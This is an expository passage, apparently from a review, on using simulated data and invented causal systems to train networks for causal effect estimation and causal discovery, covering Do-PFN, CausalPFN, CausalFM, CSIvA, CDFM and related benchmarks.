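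Interventions in the training runs also need to separate variables that normally change together. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (Yao, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in climate emulators, which are fast learned substitutes for climate models. In the historical record, carbon dioxide rises as the sea surface warms. An emulator can predict the atmosphere accurately while attributing to carbon dioxide some of the warming that came from the sea. The error appears only when a user changes one and holds the other fixed. Even if both values are ordinary, their combination is missing from the training data. One remedy is to run physics simulations in which carbon dioxide varies at random, independently of sea temperature.

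Yao and colleagues propose a method that avoids those extra runs. They fix the emulator's carbon dioxide input at a reference value, add the gas's immediate effect back in using known radiation physics, and retrain the emulator briefly on its original data. This reduced the overall climate error by 18–32% in tests where carbon dioxide and sea temperature departed sharply from their usual relationship. The missing causal information came from an equation for how carbon dioxide first acts on the atmosphere.

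Like Reservoir's reactive mode, the simulator that Dudley and colleagues used for their forecaster triggers interventions based on the state of the epidemic. A quarter of its runs include measures such as lockdowns, which start once new cases pass a threshold between 0.1% and 1% of the population. To learn what a lockdown does, a network would need to train on randomly timed lockdowns or on paired runs with and without one. Dudley and Eisenberg list estimating treatment effects from such simulators as future work.

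The mechanisms and the observation model need to vary too. When Dudley and colleagues trained a forecaster only on textbook epidemics with a latent stage, it predicted unchecked exponential growth for places where lockdowns had already slowed COVID-19. The textbook runs had no lockdowns, so the network hadn't been trained on epidemics whose growth slowed early. The runs also lacked symptomless spread, seasons, under-reporting and delays. Because the researchers removed all of these at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributes.

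Reporting matters because a change in detection can look like a change in infections. If an agency goes from detecting 10% of infections to detecting 40%, reported cases quadruple even if the true number stays flat. A network trained only on perfect records will mistake this for an outbreak. If its training data also includes many simulated agencies that improve their testing, it can learn that better detection is another possible cause.

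### Surrogates trained with and without lockdowns

The clearest comparison of training with and without interventions comes from research on surrogates, which are faster models trained to imitate detailed simulators. Researchers use them because the simulators can be too slow for trying out many policies. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a surrogate also responds to policies the way the simulator does.

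The simulator places people on a square grid, where they catch a disease from infected neighbours, recover, and later lose their immunity. A lockdown sets the chance of transmission to zero for about five time steps, starting between steps 5 and 10. The surrogate models track only the total numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people. One is a set of standard epidemic equations, one is a recurrent neural network (which processes a sequence step by step), and one is a hybrid that feeds the equations' output into such a network.

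A surrogate is interventionally consistent if it responds to interventions in the same way as the detailed simulator. For example, applying a lockdown in the surrogate should give the same result as applying the matching lockdown in the simulator and then adding up the totals. Dyer and colleagues train the surrogate to minimise the difference between the two resulting distributions, averaged over a chosen range of interventions. At the same time, they train a second network to translate the simulator's parameters into the surrogate's, since an infection rate between neighbours on a grid has no exact equivalent in a model of totals.

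They trained each surrogate once on runs without lockdowns and once on a mixture of runs with and without them. Both training sets covered a wide range of infection rates and starting conditions. The table gives the mean squared error on new simulator runs, as the median of five repetitions.

| Surrogate | Tests that include lockdowns: trained without | Trained with | Tests without lockdowns: trained without | Trained with |
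|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations only | 2.24 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 1.84 |
| Neural network only | 4.94 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Hybrid | 1.85 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Of the surrogates trained without lockdowns, the hybrid had the lowest error on ordinary runs, so a developer who tested only on those would have chosen it. In one example with a lockdown, it predicted that infections would rise for a while and then return to roughly their usual course, but in the simulator the lockdown worked. Training with lockdowns reduced the hybrid's error on the lockdown tests by more than 80% and modestly increased its error on ordinary runs. The equations alone had four times as much error on ordinary runs after this training, perhaps because they were too rigid to match both situations.

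Some of the surrogates would also have led to the wrong decision. In the simulator, any lockdown leads to fewer infections than none. In five repetitions, the neural network trained without lockdowns never ranked "no lockdown" as the worst option, and once ranked it as the best. No surrogate trained with lockdowns ranked it as the best, but the equations failed to rank it last in two of the five repetitions.

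The model failed here because the runs without lockdowns contained no examples of transmission stopping and restarting, just as the hospital that treated every severe case had no records of severe cases left untreated. Unlike the failure in the simulated hospital, this one wasn't caused by confounding, since no policy was reacting to anything in those runs. A surrogate that is accurate on average can also be wrong about individual interventions. If its average difference from the simulator is 0.01, as many as one intervention in ten could still have a difference of 0.1 or more. The models were only compared with the simulator, so the results don't show how well any of them would predict a real lockdown.

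### Instrumented data

A simulator prior generates typical cases, which may not include the one a user cares about. Wilke proposes building training data from simulations of particular real objects instead, and calls the result instrumented data. Each item starts from a real observation, such as a photograph or a medical scan, and a processing pipeline infers a simulation model from it. The item stores the observation, the model, the computed result and a record of the checks performed. It also lists influences outside the model, such as camera angle or lighting, so that a learner can account for them.

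The inferred parameters come with ranges, so one photograph gives a set of possible simulations. Anyone who has the item can intervene on it by changing a parameter and rerunning the solver, for example to see what would happen if a bracket were made of stainless steel or carried twice the load. Ordinary simulated data allow this too, but only for cases that someone thought to generate. Historical records describe real cases but don't include a simulation that can be rerun.

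So far Wilke has demonstrated producing one such item. In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026), Wilke gave a team of language-model agents a single photograph of a steel shelf bracket. The agents estimated its dimensions, material and likely load, ran seven simulations, and reported that it would fail. This took 22 minutes and cost about a dollar. The runs used different assumptions about how the screws held the bracket and where the load sat, and the predicted sag ranged from 6.6 to 33.8 millimetres.

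Wilke then measured the bracket. Five of the eleven geometric parameters were outside the agents' own range of plus or minus 15%. The agents had estimated the arm at 125 millimetres when it was 150, and the thickness at 2.5 when it was 3.0. These errors partly cancel in the agents' bending formula, which gives a stress of 480 megapascals with their dimensions and 400 with the measured ones. Both are well above the 200 megapascals that they assumed the steel could bear, so the errors don't change the verdict. But the verdict also depends on a load of 200 newtons that the agents guessed from the picture. Wilke treats the ranges as the agents' own opinion, not as calibrated uncertainty, and requires an engineer to approve every report.

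The rest of the proposal is untested. Wilke expects engineers' corrections to make the pipeline more accurate over time, and hopes that a mature pipeline could check the work of others, but the demonstration stopped after one round of measurement. Nobody trained a network on the bracket data, so there is no evidence yet that a network learns causes better from instrumented data than from an ordinary simulator with randomised interventions.

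Wilke's most ambitious suggestion, labeled speculative, is to use the simulated data to train large scientific models. Training on N instrumented items could improve results on causal reasoning tests as much as training on ρN samples of ordinary web data, with ρ greater than 1. A fair test would train two models with the same amount of computation, one on each kind of data, and a ρ of 1 or less would refute the idea. Wilke also warns that when the pipeline handles unfamiliar kinds of objects, training on its output could build its errors into the model on a large scale. For such objects, Wilke recommends using the simulations only as a tool that a language model can consult about the direction and rough size of an effect.

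## Can training on invented causal systems teach a model to estimate real effects?

Wilke's instrumented data would describe particular real objects, whereas causal PFNs are trained on huge numbers of random causal systems that don't represent anything in particular. The idea is that a network trained to estimate effects in enough invented systems will also be able to estimate them in a real one, using only that system's historical records and without any retraining.

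### How Do-PFN learns

Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained one of the first networks of this kind. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The program draws a random SCM with up to ten variables. It decides which variables influence which, then computes each one by adding up its causes with random weights, applying a simple function (a square, an S-shaped curve, or a function that replaces negative values with zero) and adding noise.
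2. It runs the SCM without interfering and saves between 10 and 2,200 records of a treatment, an outcome and some other characteristics. The records may leave out a confounder.
3. It draws new individuals from the same SCM, notes their characteristics before treatment, sets the treatment to 0 or 1 from outside, and computes their outcomes.
4. The network receives all the records from step 2, plus the characteristics and treatment of an individual from step 3. It predicts that individual's outcome as a probability distribution, and the training algorithm compares the prediction with the true outcome.

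The loss for one individual is

−log q(y | do(t), x, D)

where D is the set of records, x the individual's characteristics, t the treatment, y the true outcome, and q the probability that the network gave to it. The loss is small when the network considered the true outcome likely.

This resembles the third design for the simulated hospital, in which the records followed the doctors' policy and only the treatment behind the label was random. But that network trained on a single hospital, so it could memorise the effect. Do-PFN trains on a different system with a different effect in every round, so it has to estimate the effect from the records.

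Robertson and colleagues prove that this training brings the network's predictions as close as possible to the true distribution of outcomes under each intervention, on average over the simulated systems. The guarantee depends on the prior, so it doesn't cover a real system that the prior would rarely produce. It also doesn't imply that the records always contain enough information to determine the effect.

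Do-PFN has 7.3 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model. Training took 48 hours on one RTX 2080, a gaming graphics card.

### Six kinds of test system

The researchers tested Do-PFN on six kinds of simulated system, with 100 datasets of each. The first three have a recorded confounder, a recorded mediator (a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome), or both. The fourth has an unrecorded confounder, so its effect isn't identifiable. The fifth requires back-door adjustment, which means comparing individuals with the same recorded characteristics, such as hospital patients with the same severity. The sixth requires front-door adjustment, which works despite an unrecorded confounder if the treatment acts through a recorded mediator that the confounder doesn't influence.

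Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better than ordinary prediction methods, including TabPFN. It also did significantly better than Dont-PFN, a network trained on the same random SCMs but to predict outcomes without any intervention. This shows that variety in the training systems wasn't enough and that the simulated interventions made a difference. In systems where the treatment was unrelated to the other characteristics, ordinary methods did about as well as Do-PFN because there was no confounding to correct.

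The researchers also compared Do-PFN with two models built with DoWhy, a causal analysis library, and gave those models the true causal graph. On average, Do-PFN predicted outcomes more accurately than one of them and less accurately than the other. Its accuracy at estimating effects was statistically indistinguishable from that of the better model. Do-PFN tended to predict outcomes that were slightly too high, by about the same amount with and without treatment, so subtracting one prediction from the other to estimate the effect mostly removed the error.

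These are good results for a network that was not given the graph. However, the test systems used the same three functions and the same range of weights as the training systems. The tests show that Do-PFN can estimate effects in new systems from the family it trained on, which is much easier than estimating them in whatever system produced a real dataset.

Two further tests used real data, on smartphone sales at Amazon and admissions to American law schools. Nobody had run experiments to measure the true effects, so the researchers took a widely accepted causal graph for each dataset, fitted a model to it, and used that model's simulated outcomes as the truth. Do-PFN did well on both tests by this standard.

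### Three ways to choose the invented systems

CausalPFN, by Vahid Balazadeh and colleagues, came out at the same time as Do-PFN. Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025) then introduced CausalFM in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. The three causal PFNs differ in what they predict and in which systems their priors include.

| Network | Parameters | Prediction | Training systems |
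|---|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | 7.3 million | An individual's outcome under an intervention | Random graphs, some with hidden confounders |
| CausalPFN | 20 million | The average outcome under an intervention, for people with given characteristics | Only systems without hidden confounders |
| CausalFM | 2.7 million | The difference between an individual's outcomes with and without treatment | A separate network for each of three settings |

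According to Stith and colleagues, CausalPFN's developers generate data by creating a neural network with random weights and using some of its internal values as the columns of a table, as TabPFN's developers did. One of these values is the average outcome for people with given characteristics and a given treatment, and the program adds noise to it to get individual outcomes. This gives the correct label directly, without running the system many times to estimate the average from individual outcomes.

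Ma and colleagues built separate versions of CausalFM for back-door adjustment, front-door adjustment and instruments, such as the supply shortage that halved everyone's chance of treatment. In each setting, they group the variables by role. Within the group of patient characteristics, a random neural network can generate any causal links, because those links don't affect how to calculate the treatment's effect. Between groups, the program generates only the links that the setting permits.

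The instrument version also assumes that the hidden confounder and the treatment have effects on the outcome that add together. The hospital example meets this condition because treatment adds 20 points for both severe and mild patients. A drug that helped only severe patients would violate it.

### A benchmark on job-training data

Stith and colleagues tested all three networks on two datasets derived from economist Robert LaLonde's well-known 1986 study of a job-training programme, one with 16,177 people and the other with 2,675. Both datasets combine people who received the training with people from general surveys. The two groups differ in many ways, so confounding is strong.

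The characteristics in these datasets come from real people, but a generative model fitted to the data supplies the outcomes, so the researchers know the exact effect for each person. There is also no hidden confounding, because the simulated outcomes depend only on recorded characteristics. The benchmark therefore judges estimates against simulated effects rather than the results of a real experiment, and it can't test what happens when an important variable is missing.

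The results are averages over ten simulated versions of each dataset. One measure is the typical error in the effects estimated for individual people (the square root of the mean squared error). The other is the relative error in the estimated average effect, where 0.17 means the estimate was off by 17% of the true effect.

| Method | Individual error, larger dataset (thousands of dollars) | Individual error, smaller dataset | Relative error in average effect, larger dataset | Relative error in average effect, smaller dataset | Running time (seconds) |
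|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 8.97 | 14.00 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 18 |
| Do-PFN | 11.96 | 20.20 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 115 |
| CausalFM | 12.34 | 22.27 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 31 |
| T-learner | 9.04 | 13.65 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1,803 |
| X-learner | 11.90 | 20.30 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 2,707 |
| Inverse weighting | – | – | 0.15 | 0.08 | – |

The T-learner fits one model to treated people and another to untreated people, then subtracts their predictions. The X-learner adds a second stage. Inverse weighting gives more weight to people who received a treatment that was unlikely for someone like them, and estimates only the average effect. The researchers tuned the standard methods separately for every dataset, and this tuning accounts for most of the methods' running time.

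CausalPFN estimated individual effects roughly as well as the best standard method and was about a hundred times faster. Do-PFN and CausalFM did much worse on the average effect, with relative errors of 0.88 to 0.95. Those estimates are close to useless, because always estimating zero effect would give a relative error of 1. Stith and colleagues found that both networks consistently shrank the effect towards zero.

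The benchmark paper attributes CausalPFN's advantage partly to its prior, which contains only systems that satisfy the back-door assumptions. This restriction can't be the whole explanation, because the benchmark used the back-door version of CausalFM, which has the same restriction and came last of the three models. The networks also differ in size, in the variety of their training systems and in what they predict, and the benchmark doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

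Ma and colleagues had reported a different order on another simulated version of LaLonde's data. CausalFM had the lowest individual error, at 0.478 on their scale, followed by Do-PFN at 0.482 and CausalPFN at 0.528. All three beat the six standard methods, the best of which scored 0.652. In both comparisons, an author of the comparison had helped to develop the winning network. Jesse Cresswell, who worked on the benchmark with Stith, is also an author of CausalPFN. The ranking seems to depend heavily on how the researchers simulate the outcomes.

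Ma and colleagues also tested the other two versions of CausalFM on simulated data with hidden confounders. CausalFM had a lower error than the best standard method with a yes-or-no instrument (0.422 against 0.427) and in the front-door setting (0.847 against 0.889), but a higher error with a continuous instrument (0.579 against 0.516). Do-PFN, which uses one network for every setting, did worse than CausalFM in all three, with errors of 0.523, 1.274 and 0.675 respectively. Building the right assumptions into the prior seems to help, although most of these differences are small compared with the variation between datasets.

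### When more records don't help

The network trained on equal numbers of hospitals from the two rival models gave an estimate of +8 points, between the true effects of +20 and −4, however many records it received. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after seeing the records = odds before × P(records | first model) / P(records | rival model)

Both models give the same probability to any set of treatment and outcome records, so the ratio of the two probabilities is exactly 1 and the odds stay at the 1 to 1 the programmer chose.

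Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this. They start with assumptions under which some formula gives the right effect. If there is no confounding, for example, the formula is the recovery rate of treated patients minus that of untreated patients, which is −4 points in the hospital. The rival model satisfies this assumption, while the first model violates it but produces the same records. Under the theorem, if the prior includes such violations, the network's estimate generally won't converge on the right answer, even for systems that satisfy the assumption. For a hospital that follows the rival model, the network would estimate +8 points instead of −4.

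However, the violations may happen to cancel out. Suppose the programmer added a third kind of hospital, as common as the first, with the same records and an effect of −28 points. The two confounded kinds would then have an average effect of −4 points, and the estimate would be correct for unconfounded hospitals but still wrong for both confounded kinds.

CausalPFN and CausalFM are trained only on systems whose effects are identifiable. In support of this restriction, Stith and colleagues report that CausalPFN's estimate converges on the true effect as the number of records grows if and only if the effect is identifiable within the model's prior.

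But a restricted prior can produce wrong estimates when its assumptions are false. If a network trained only on systems without hidden confounders were given the hospital's records without severity, it would settle on about −4 points and become more confident as the number of records grew, even if treatment really added 20. The user could not detect the error from the records. Ma and colleagues leave users to decide from their own knowledge which setting applies, and recommend a separate sensitivity analysis if they have doubts.

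Robertson and colleagues defend the broader prior by arguing that a network should report uncertainty when the records don't determine the effect. Do-PFN did this in the tests with an unrecorded confounder, giving widely spread predictions with intervals that contained the true outcome about as often as they should have. It was also more accurate than the other methods there, perhaps because the simple equations produce patterns in the records that narrow down the possible effects. Real systems may not produce such patterns. The width of the intervals also depends on how much hidden confounding the programmer put into the prior, so intervals that are right for simulated systems may be too narrow or too wide for a real one.

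Do-PFN's output can also hide the most important uncertainty, which is about the recovery rate, because it predicts an individual patient's outcome. In the mixture of two hospitals, the recovery rate for treated patients is either 70% or 58%, and the best possible prediction for a treated patient is a 64% chance of recovery. A user couldn't distinguish this from a prediction made when the rate is known to be 64%. CausalPFN predicts the rate itself, so it could show both possibilities if its developers trained it on such hospitals. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that how Do-PFN's uncertainty relates to the formal limits on what records can identify needs more work.

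### A bias towards weak confounding

Even with every confounder on record, the choice of invented systems can distort the estimate. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, call this prior-induced confounding bias. They measure the strength of confounding in a dataset as

Δ = true average effect − (average outcome of the treated − average outcome of the untreated)

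In the hospital, Δ is 20 − (−4) = 24 percentage points, or about 0.49 standard deviations of the outcome. The researchers generated 512 datasets each from the priors of TabPFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM and found that Δ was mostly close to zero. Random systems tend to have little confounding because the program draws the treatment and outcome rules separately, and the two rarely depend on the same variables.

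Training on such systems gives a network a prior that the raw comparison between treated and untreated people is about right. Given a limited number of records from the hospital, this time including severity, its estimate of the effect would tend to fall between the raw −4 and the true +20.

More records can remove this bias, provided that the prior contains at least some strongly confounded systems, but the bias may shrink more slowly than the margin of error. Suppose a hospital collects 100 times as many records. The margin of error normally becomes 10 times smaller. If the bias becomes only 3 times smaller, a bias that was a third of the margin of error will now be slightly larger than it, and the narrower interval around the estimate will miss the truth.

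Melnychuk and colleagues correct the bias without retraining the network, by adapting a standard statistical method. It requires an estimate of each person's chance of treatment, π(x), as well as the predicted outcomes with and without treatment, μ₁(x) and μ₀(x). The corrected effect is the average over all people of

μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) + (A − π(x)) / (π(x)(1 − π(x))) × (Y − μ_A(x))

where A is 1 for treated people and 0 for untreated people, Y is the actual outcome, and μ_A(x) is the prediction for the treatment that the person received. The first part is the network's own estimate, and the rest uses its errors on the recorded outcomes to adjust it.

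For example, suppose a network predicts that 40% of untreated severe patients recover, when only 30% do, but gets the hospital's other recovery rates right. It then estimates an effect of 10 points for severe patients and 20 for mild ones, or 15 on average. Severe patients have a 20% chance of going untreated, so each of the 100 untreated severe patients gets a weight of 5. Together they represent all 500 severe patients, who make up half of the hospital. Correcting the 10-point error therefore adds 5 points to the average effect, which brings it to the correct 20.

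The remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the predicted outcomes and the estimated chances of treatment, so it is small if either error is small. However, the correction can only use recorded characteristics, so it wouldn't help if the hospital hadn't recorded severity.

The researchers get a full distribution for the effect by applying the correction to many plausible versions of the outcome and treatment functions. PFNs don't supply these versions directly, since they give a separate prediction for each person. The researchers build each version by drawing an imaginary record from the predictions, updating the predictions as if the record were real, and repeating this 100 times. TabPFN makes the initial predictions, and a statistical formula that needs less compute does the updates.

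On synthetic data with strong confounding, the correction improved the estimates from both TabPFN and CausalPFN and brought their distributions closer to that of the standard method, which is known to be reliable in large samples. The improvement weakened somewhat above about 1,000 records, apparently because TabPFN estimates the chance of treatment poorly when that chance is close to 0 or 1. Melnychuk and colleagues conclude that current PFNs are mainly useful for medium-sized datasets.

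They also tested the networks on 77 benchmark datasets from a 2016 competition, with ten runs on each. For TabPFN, they compared two corrected versions with two uncorrected ones, and a corrected version came closest to the standard method's distribution in 71% of runs. The results for CausalPFN were mixed. The uncorrected version came closest in 54% of runs with one setting, although it was compared with two corrected versions, and in 40% with another. For both networks, the corrected versions did better more often than not on a second measure, which was how often intervals contain the true effect.

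The researchers suggest that CausalPFN needed less correction because its training had already included the results of interventions. The confounding in the competition datasets also matched the networks' priors. This supports their account of the bias, but it also means a network can look reliable on a popular benchmark and still be biased in a hospital where doctors are highly selective about which patients they treat.

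### Networks that give a range

If the records are compatible with many effects, a network can report the range instead of a single estimate. Bellot and Dhir (2026) designed a prior for this purpose in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*. The prior has to include every possible system, because an omitted system could have an effect outside the reported range.

Training on invented causal systems is feasible when each variable has only a few possible values. With a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, every patient belongs to one of eight types, however complicated the hidden causes are. The doctor either treats the patient or doesn't, and the patient either always recovers, never recovers, recovers only with treatment, or recovers only without it. Any causal system in which treatment comes before recovery can be described by the proportion of patients in each type. Bellot and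 Dhir draw these proportions at random, so that every combination can occur.

They prove that as records accumulate, the network's distribution narrows to exactly the answers that fit the records. For the hospital without severity data, the distribution for the recovery rate if everyone were treated would narrow to the range between 29% and 79%, the same range calculated by hand earlier.

So far the network has been tested only on systems with two yes-or-no variables. With 400 records, its ranges were 0.63 wide on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and always contained the true value. An existing sampling method produced ranges of the same width but took 1.5 seconds, compared with the network's 25 milliseconds. Larger problems will be much harder. If five yes-or-no variables influence recovery, a patient could respond to them in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways.

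A range from 29% to 79% is also too wide to guide most decisions. Sensitivity analysis narrows it by assuming a limit on the strength of hidden confounding. In one common version, the marginal sensitivity model, knowing the hidden factor can multiply or divide a patient's odds of treatment by at most a number Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding, and the recovery rate with treatment is the 58% in the records. In the hospital's true model, the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for severe patients, 1 to 4 for mild patients and 1 to 1 overall, so the correct Γ is 4. This gives a range of about 36% to 74%, which includes the true 70%. An analyst who assumed a Γ of 2 would get a range of about 44% to 69%, which excludes the true rate.

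In *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to do this calculation for new datasets. It predicts the two ends of the range, whereas Bellot and Dhir's network predicts the effect, and the user must then find the ends of the distribution. Javurek and colleagues chose to predict the ends because the records determine them for a given Γ. How likely the effect is to lie at any particular point between them depends entirely on the prior.

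Predicting a range made the training data harder to produce. A simulator can calculate the true effect in an invented system, but the ends of the range depend on every other system that would produce the same records. For each invented system, the researchers' program searches for the hidden confounding that would push the outcome as high or as low as possible without changing the records. It repeats the search for 50 trade-offs between a more extreme outcome and stronger confounding, starting each search from the previous solution to save time.

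The researchers trained the network on 10,000 synthetic datasets, which yielded more than a billion training examples for each end of the range. Training took almost 20 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip. On new synthetic datasets, the network's 90% intervals contained the true upper end 90.3% of the time and the true lower end 89.5% of the time. The user still has to choose Γ and can't tell from the records whether the choice is right.

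### Training on counterfactual outcomes

Some newer causal PFNs are built for different kinds of questions. Stith and colleagues list CCPFN, which estimates how outcomes change over a continuous range of doses, and CausalLongPFN, which predicts the results of a planned sequence of treatments. A third, TabPFN-CFM, predicts ordinary outcomes, outcomes under intervention and counterfactual outcomes, and can also use a causal graph if the user has one.

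To train CausalFM, Ma and colleagues simulate each patient twice, once with treatment and once without, using the same random noise both times. The training label is the difference between the two outcomes.

A network can learn the average of these differences from records that identify the effect. Such records usually don't determine how the differences are distributed, because even perfect experiments usually leave counterfactuals undetermined. Suppose the hospital ran a perfect randomised trial and found that 70% of patients recover with treatment and 50% without. These rates would fit a treatment that saves 20% of patients and harms nobody, but they would also fit one that saves 50% and harms 30%, who would have recovered only without it.

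If a network is trained on invented systems that rarely include patients harmed by treatment, it will predict that treatment harms few real patients, and no amount of data from the trial will correct that prediction.

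## Can the same training teach a model to find what causes what?

The causal PFNs in the last section estimate the effect of a treatment, and most of them don't output a causal graph. Finding that graph is called causal discovery. A simulator can provide training examples for this task too, because the program that generates the data also specifies the graph.

### Training a network to output a graph

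Traditional methods analyse one dataset at a time. Some test which variables are independent of each other, and others search for the graph that scores best on a measure of fit. Ke, Chiappa and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Induce Causal Structure*, treated the problem as supervised learning instead. They trained a network called CSIvA in four steps:

1. A program draws a random graph with 5 to 80 variables.
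2. It gives each variable a random rule for responding to its causes, such as a linear equation, a small neural network or a table of probabilities.
3. It generates records, some from the undisturbed system and some after setting one randomly chosen variable from outside. A marker on each record shows which variable was set, if any.
4. The network receives the records and predicts, for each possible arrow, the probability that it exists. The training algorithm compares these predictions with the true graph.

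Unlimited records of interventions on single variables would be enough to identify the graph. With limited records, several graphs may fit the data, and the network can at best divide the probability among them. CSIvA's errors fell almost steadily as the share of interventional records rose from 0 to 100%.

Ke and colleagues then tested the network on three published causal graphs: Asia (lung disease, 8 variables), Sachs (signalling proteins, 11) and Child (congenital heart disease, 20). The best version of CSIvA got 3, 5 and 10 entries of the graph wrong, compared with 4, 9 and 14 for the best of the other methods. Predicting no arrows would give 8, 17 and 25 errors. The researchers generated the test records from the published graphs, so the results show that the training transferred to realistic graphs, but they don't show whether it works on real measurements.

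### Why records can reveal a direction

Without interventions, the network needs some other clue to which variable is the cause. *CDFM* (Qiao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that any joint distribution of two variables can come from a program in which X causes Y, and also from one in which Y causes X. We can therefore infer the direction from records only if we rule out some kinds of program beforehand.

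In some cases even a strict assumption doesn't help. Suppose X follows a standard bell curve and

Y = 0.6X + 0.8N

where N is independent noise with the same bell curve. Y then follows the standard bell curve too, and its correlation with X is 0.6. A program that draws Y first and then computes X = 0.6Y + 0.8N produces exactly the same data, so no number of records can separate the two.

Other kinds of noise can reveal which variable is the cause. Let X be 0 or 1, decided by a coin flip, and let Y be X plus a second coin flip, also worth 0 or 1. The difference Y − X is then 0 or 1 equally often, whatever the value of X. In the other direction, X must be 0 if Y is 0, must be 1 if Y is 2, and can be either if Y is 1. The uncertainty about X depends on Y, so no equation of the form X = g(Y) + independent noise fits the records. An analyst who assumes that noise is added can therefore conclude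 that X causes Y. Without that assumption, the analyst can't rule out that Y causes X, because a program could produce the same records by drawing Y first and flipping a coin for X only when Y is 1.

Qiao and colleagues tested whether this limit holds for their network, also called CDFM. They fine-tuned copies of it on pairs generated by y = x + bx³ + noise, with 100 to 500 records per pair. When b was 0 and both x and the noise followed bell curves, the network picked the right direction about half the time, no better than guessing. Setting b to 0.1 or −0.1 raised its accuracy to at least 97%. Changing the shape of the noise while keeping the equation linear raised it to 100%.

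A third variable can also help. In the coin example, the two flips are unrelated, but once we know that Y is 1, either flip determines the other. This pattern, in which two unrelated causes become related once their common effect is known, identifies a collider, and it appears even with linear equations and bell-curve noise. The opposite pattern, in which A and B are related until C is known, can come from A → C → B, A ← C ← B or A ← C → B, so we can't tell from it which of the three is right. On linear five-variable systems with bell-curve noise, a fine-tuned copy of CDFM was more accurate on graphs with more colliders, and it came close to the theoretical limit.

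### Three models with broader training

CSIvA was trained on a single family of systems for its main tests, while three models from 2026 were trained on wide mixtures of graphs, equations and noise.

*FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a network from Amazon Web Services. Its simulator generates roughly 13,000 new systems in each of 300 rounds of training. The graphs include hubs, small-world networks and patterns from gene regulation, and the equations come from linear families and more than 18 nonlinear ones. CDFM's simulator is similarly varied. *TabCausal* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on interventions and includes them in half of its training cases.

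| Model | Variables in training | Records in each training case | Intervention markers in the input | Hidden common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 2–50 | 100–599 | No | Separate output |
| CDFM | 2–100 | 50–4,096 | No | Two-way arrow |
| TabCausal | 2–100 | Up to 600 without interventions and 200 with | Yes | Not covered |

A simulated diabetes clinic, one of Li and colleagues' test scenarios, shows why interventions help. A week may have few completed follow-up visits because nobody flagged the high-risk patients, or because the clinic flagged them but had no free appointments. The number of visits is low in both cases, but adding appointments raises it only in the second. Across 100 such scenarios, TabCausal's F1 score was 0.68 without interventions and 0.97 with them, compared with 0.70 and 0.88 for GIES, a classical search method. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if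 a method finds most of the true arrows and adds few false ones.

FoundCause computes 45 statistics for each pair of variables and uses them alongside the raw records. Statisticians designed many of these to detect the kind of asymmetry found in the coin example. When Blöbaum and colleagues removed the 45 statistics and retrained the network on the same simulated systems, its average F1 on their benchmarks fell from 0.53 to 0.17. Most of FoundCause's success therefore depends on clues that people already knew to look for.

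With the statistics, FoundCause narrowly had the best average F1 on 14 datasets, at 0.531 against 0.516 for GRaSP, a classical search method. It came first on only three of them. Eight of the datasets are themselves simulated, mostly from published graphs. The other six contain real measurements of proteins, a laboratory device and delays in an online shop's software.

Hidden common causes remain very hard to find. With 15% of the variables in each dataset hidden, FoundCause had an F1 of 0.09 for identifying the pairs with a hidden common cause, compared with 0.05 for CDFM and 0.06 for FCI, a classical method. A hospital could not rely on any of these methods to detect that its records lack an important confounder.

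### Tests on systems with known causes

Published graphs of proteins or diseases may contain mistakes, so they are an uncertain standard. Partly to avoid this problem, Juan Gamella and colleagues built the Causal Chambers, computer-controlled physical devices whose causal links are known from physics. One of them is a light tunnel with an adjustable light source, rotating polarisers and light sensors. Turning a polariser changes the reading of a sensor behind it, but covering the sensor doesn't turn the polariser.

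Qiao and colleagues tested several methods on light tunnel data collected without interventions. CDFM found 62% of the true arrows, and 89% of the arrows it proposed were correct.

| Method | F1 on the light tunnel |
|---|---|
| CDFM | 0.73 |
| TabCausal | 0.60 |
| DirectLiNGAM (assumes linear equations and noise without a bell curve) | 0.50 |
| GES (searches for the best-scoring graph) | 0.43 |
| PC (tests for independence) | 0.28 |
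| AVICI (an earlier network trained on simulated systems) | 0.00 |

This is good evidence that training on invented systems can transfer to a real one, but the light tunnel is an unusually favourable test case. In the version that Blöbaum and colleagues used, the computer chose the tunnel's settings at random, so the data resemble a randomised experiment even though the dataset is labelled observational. Nothing influences both a setting and a sensor. In a hospital, by contrast, the severity of a patient's illness influences both treatment and recovery.

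A second task included data from 20 experimental conditions. CDFM has no input for intervention markers, so the researchers ran it on each condition separately and averaged the results. Its F1 didn't improve, perhaps because this procedure ignores which variable each experiment changed.

Li and colleagues tested TabCausal on a wider collection of real datasets, including two from the Causal Chambers. Its average F1 was 0.32 on the 13 datasets without interventions and 0.42 on the seven with them. These were the highest scores of the methods compared, but far below TabCausal's 0.81 and 0.95 on simulated systems.

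Another benchmark, from Tübingen, consists of pairs of real variables whose causal direction is known. FoundCause chose the right direction for 78 of 102 pairs, or 76%, compared with 68% for CDFM. When pairs from the same source counted for less, FoundCause scored 68%, slightly below the 70% of SLOPPY, an older method designed for pairs. The training data may have helped FoundCause, because in 35% of the two-variable training cases, the simulator applies changes meant to resemble the Tübingen data, and it applies them specifically to the cause or to the effect.

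### Clues that exist only in the simulator

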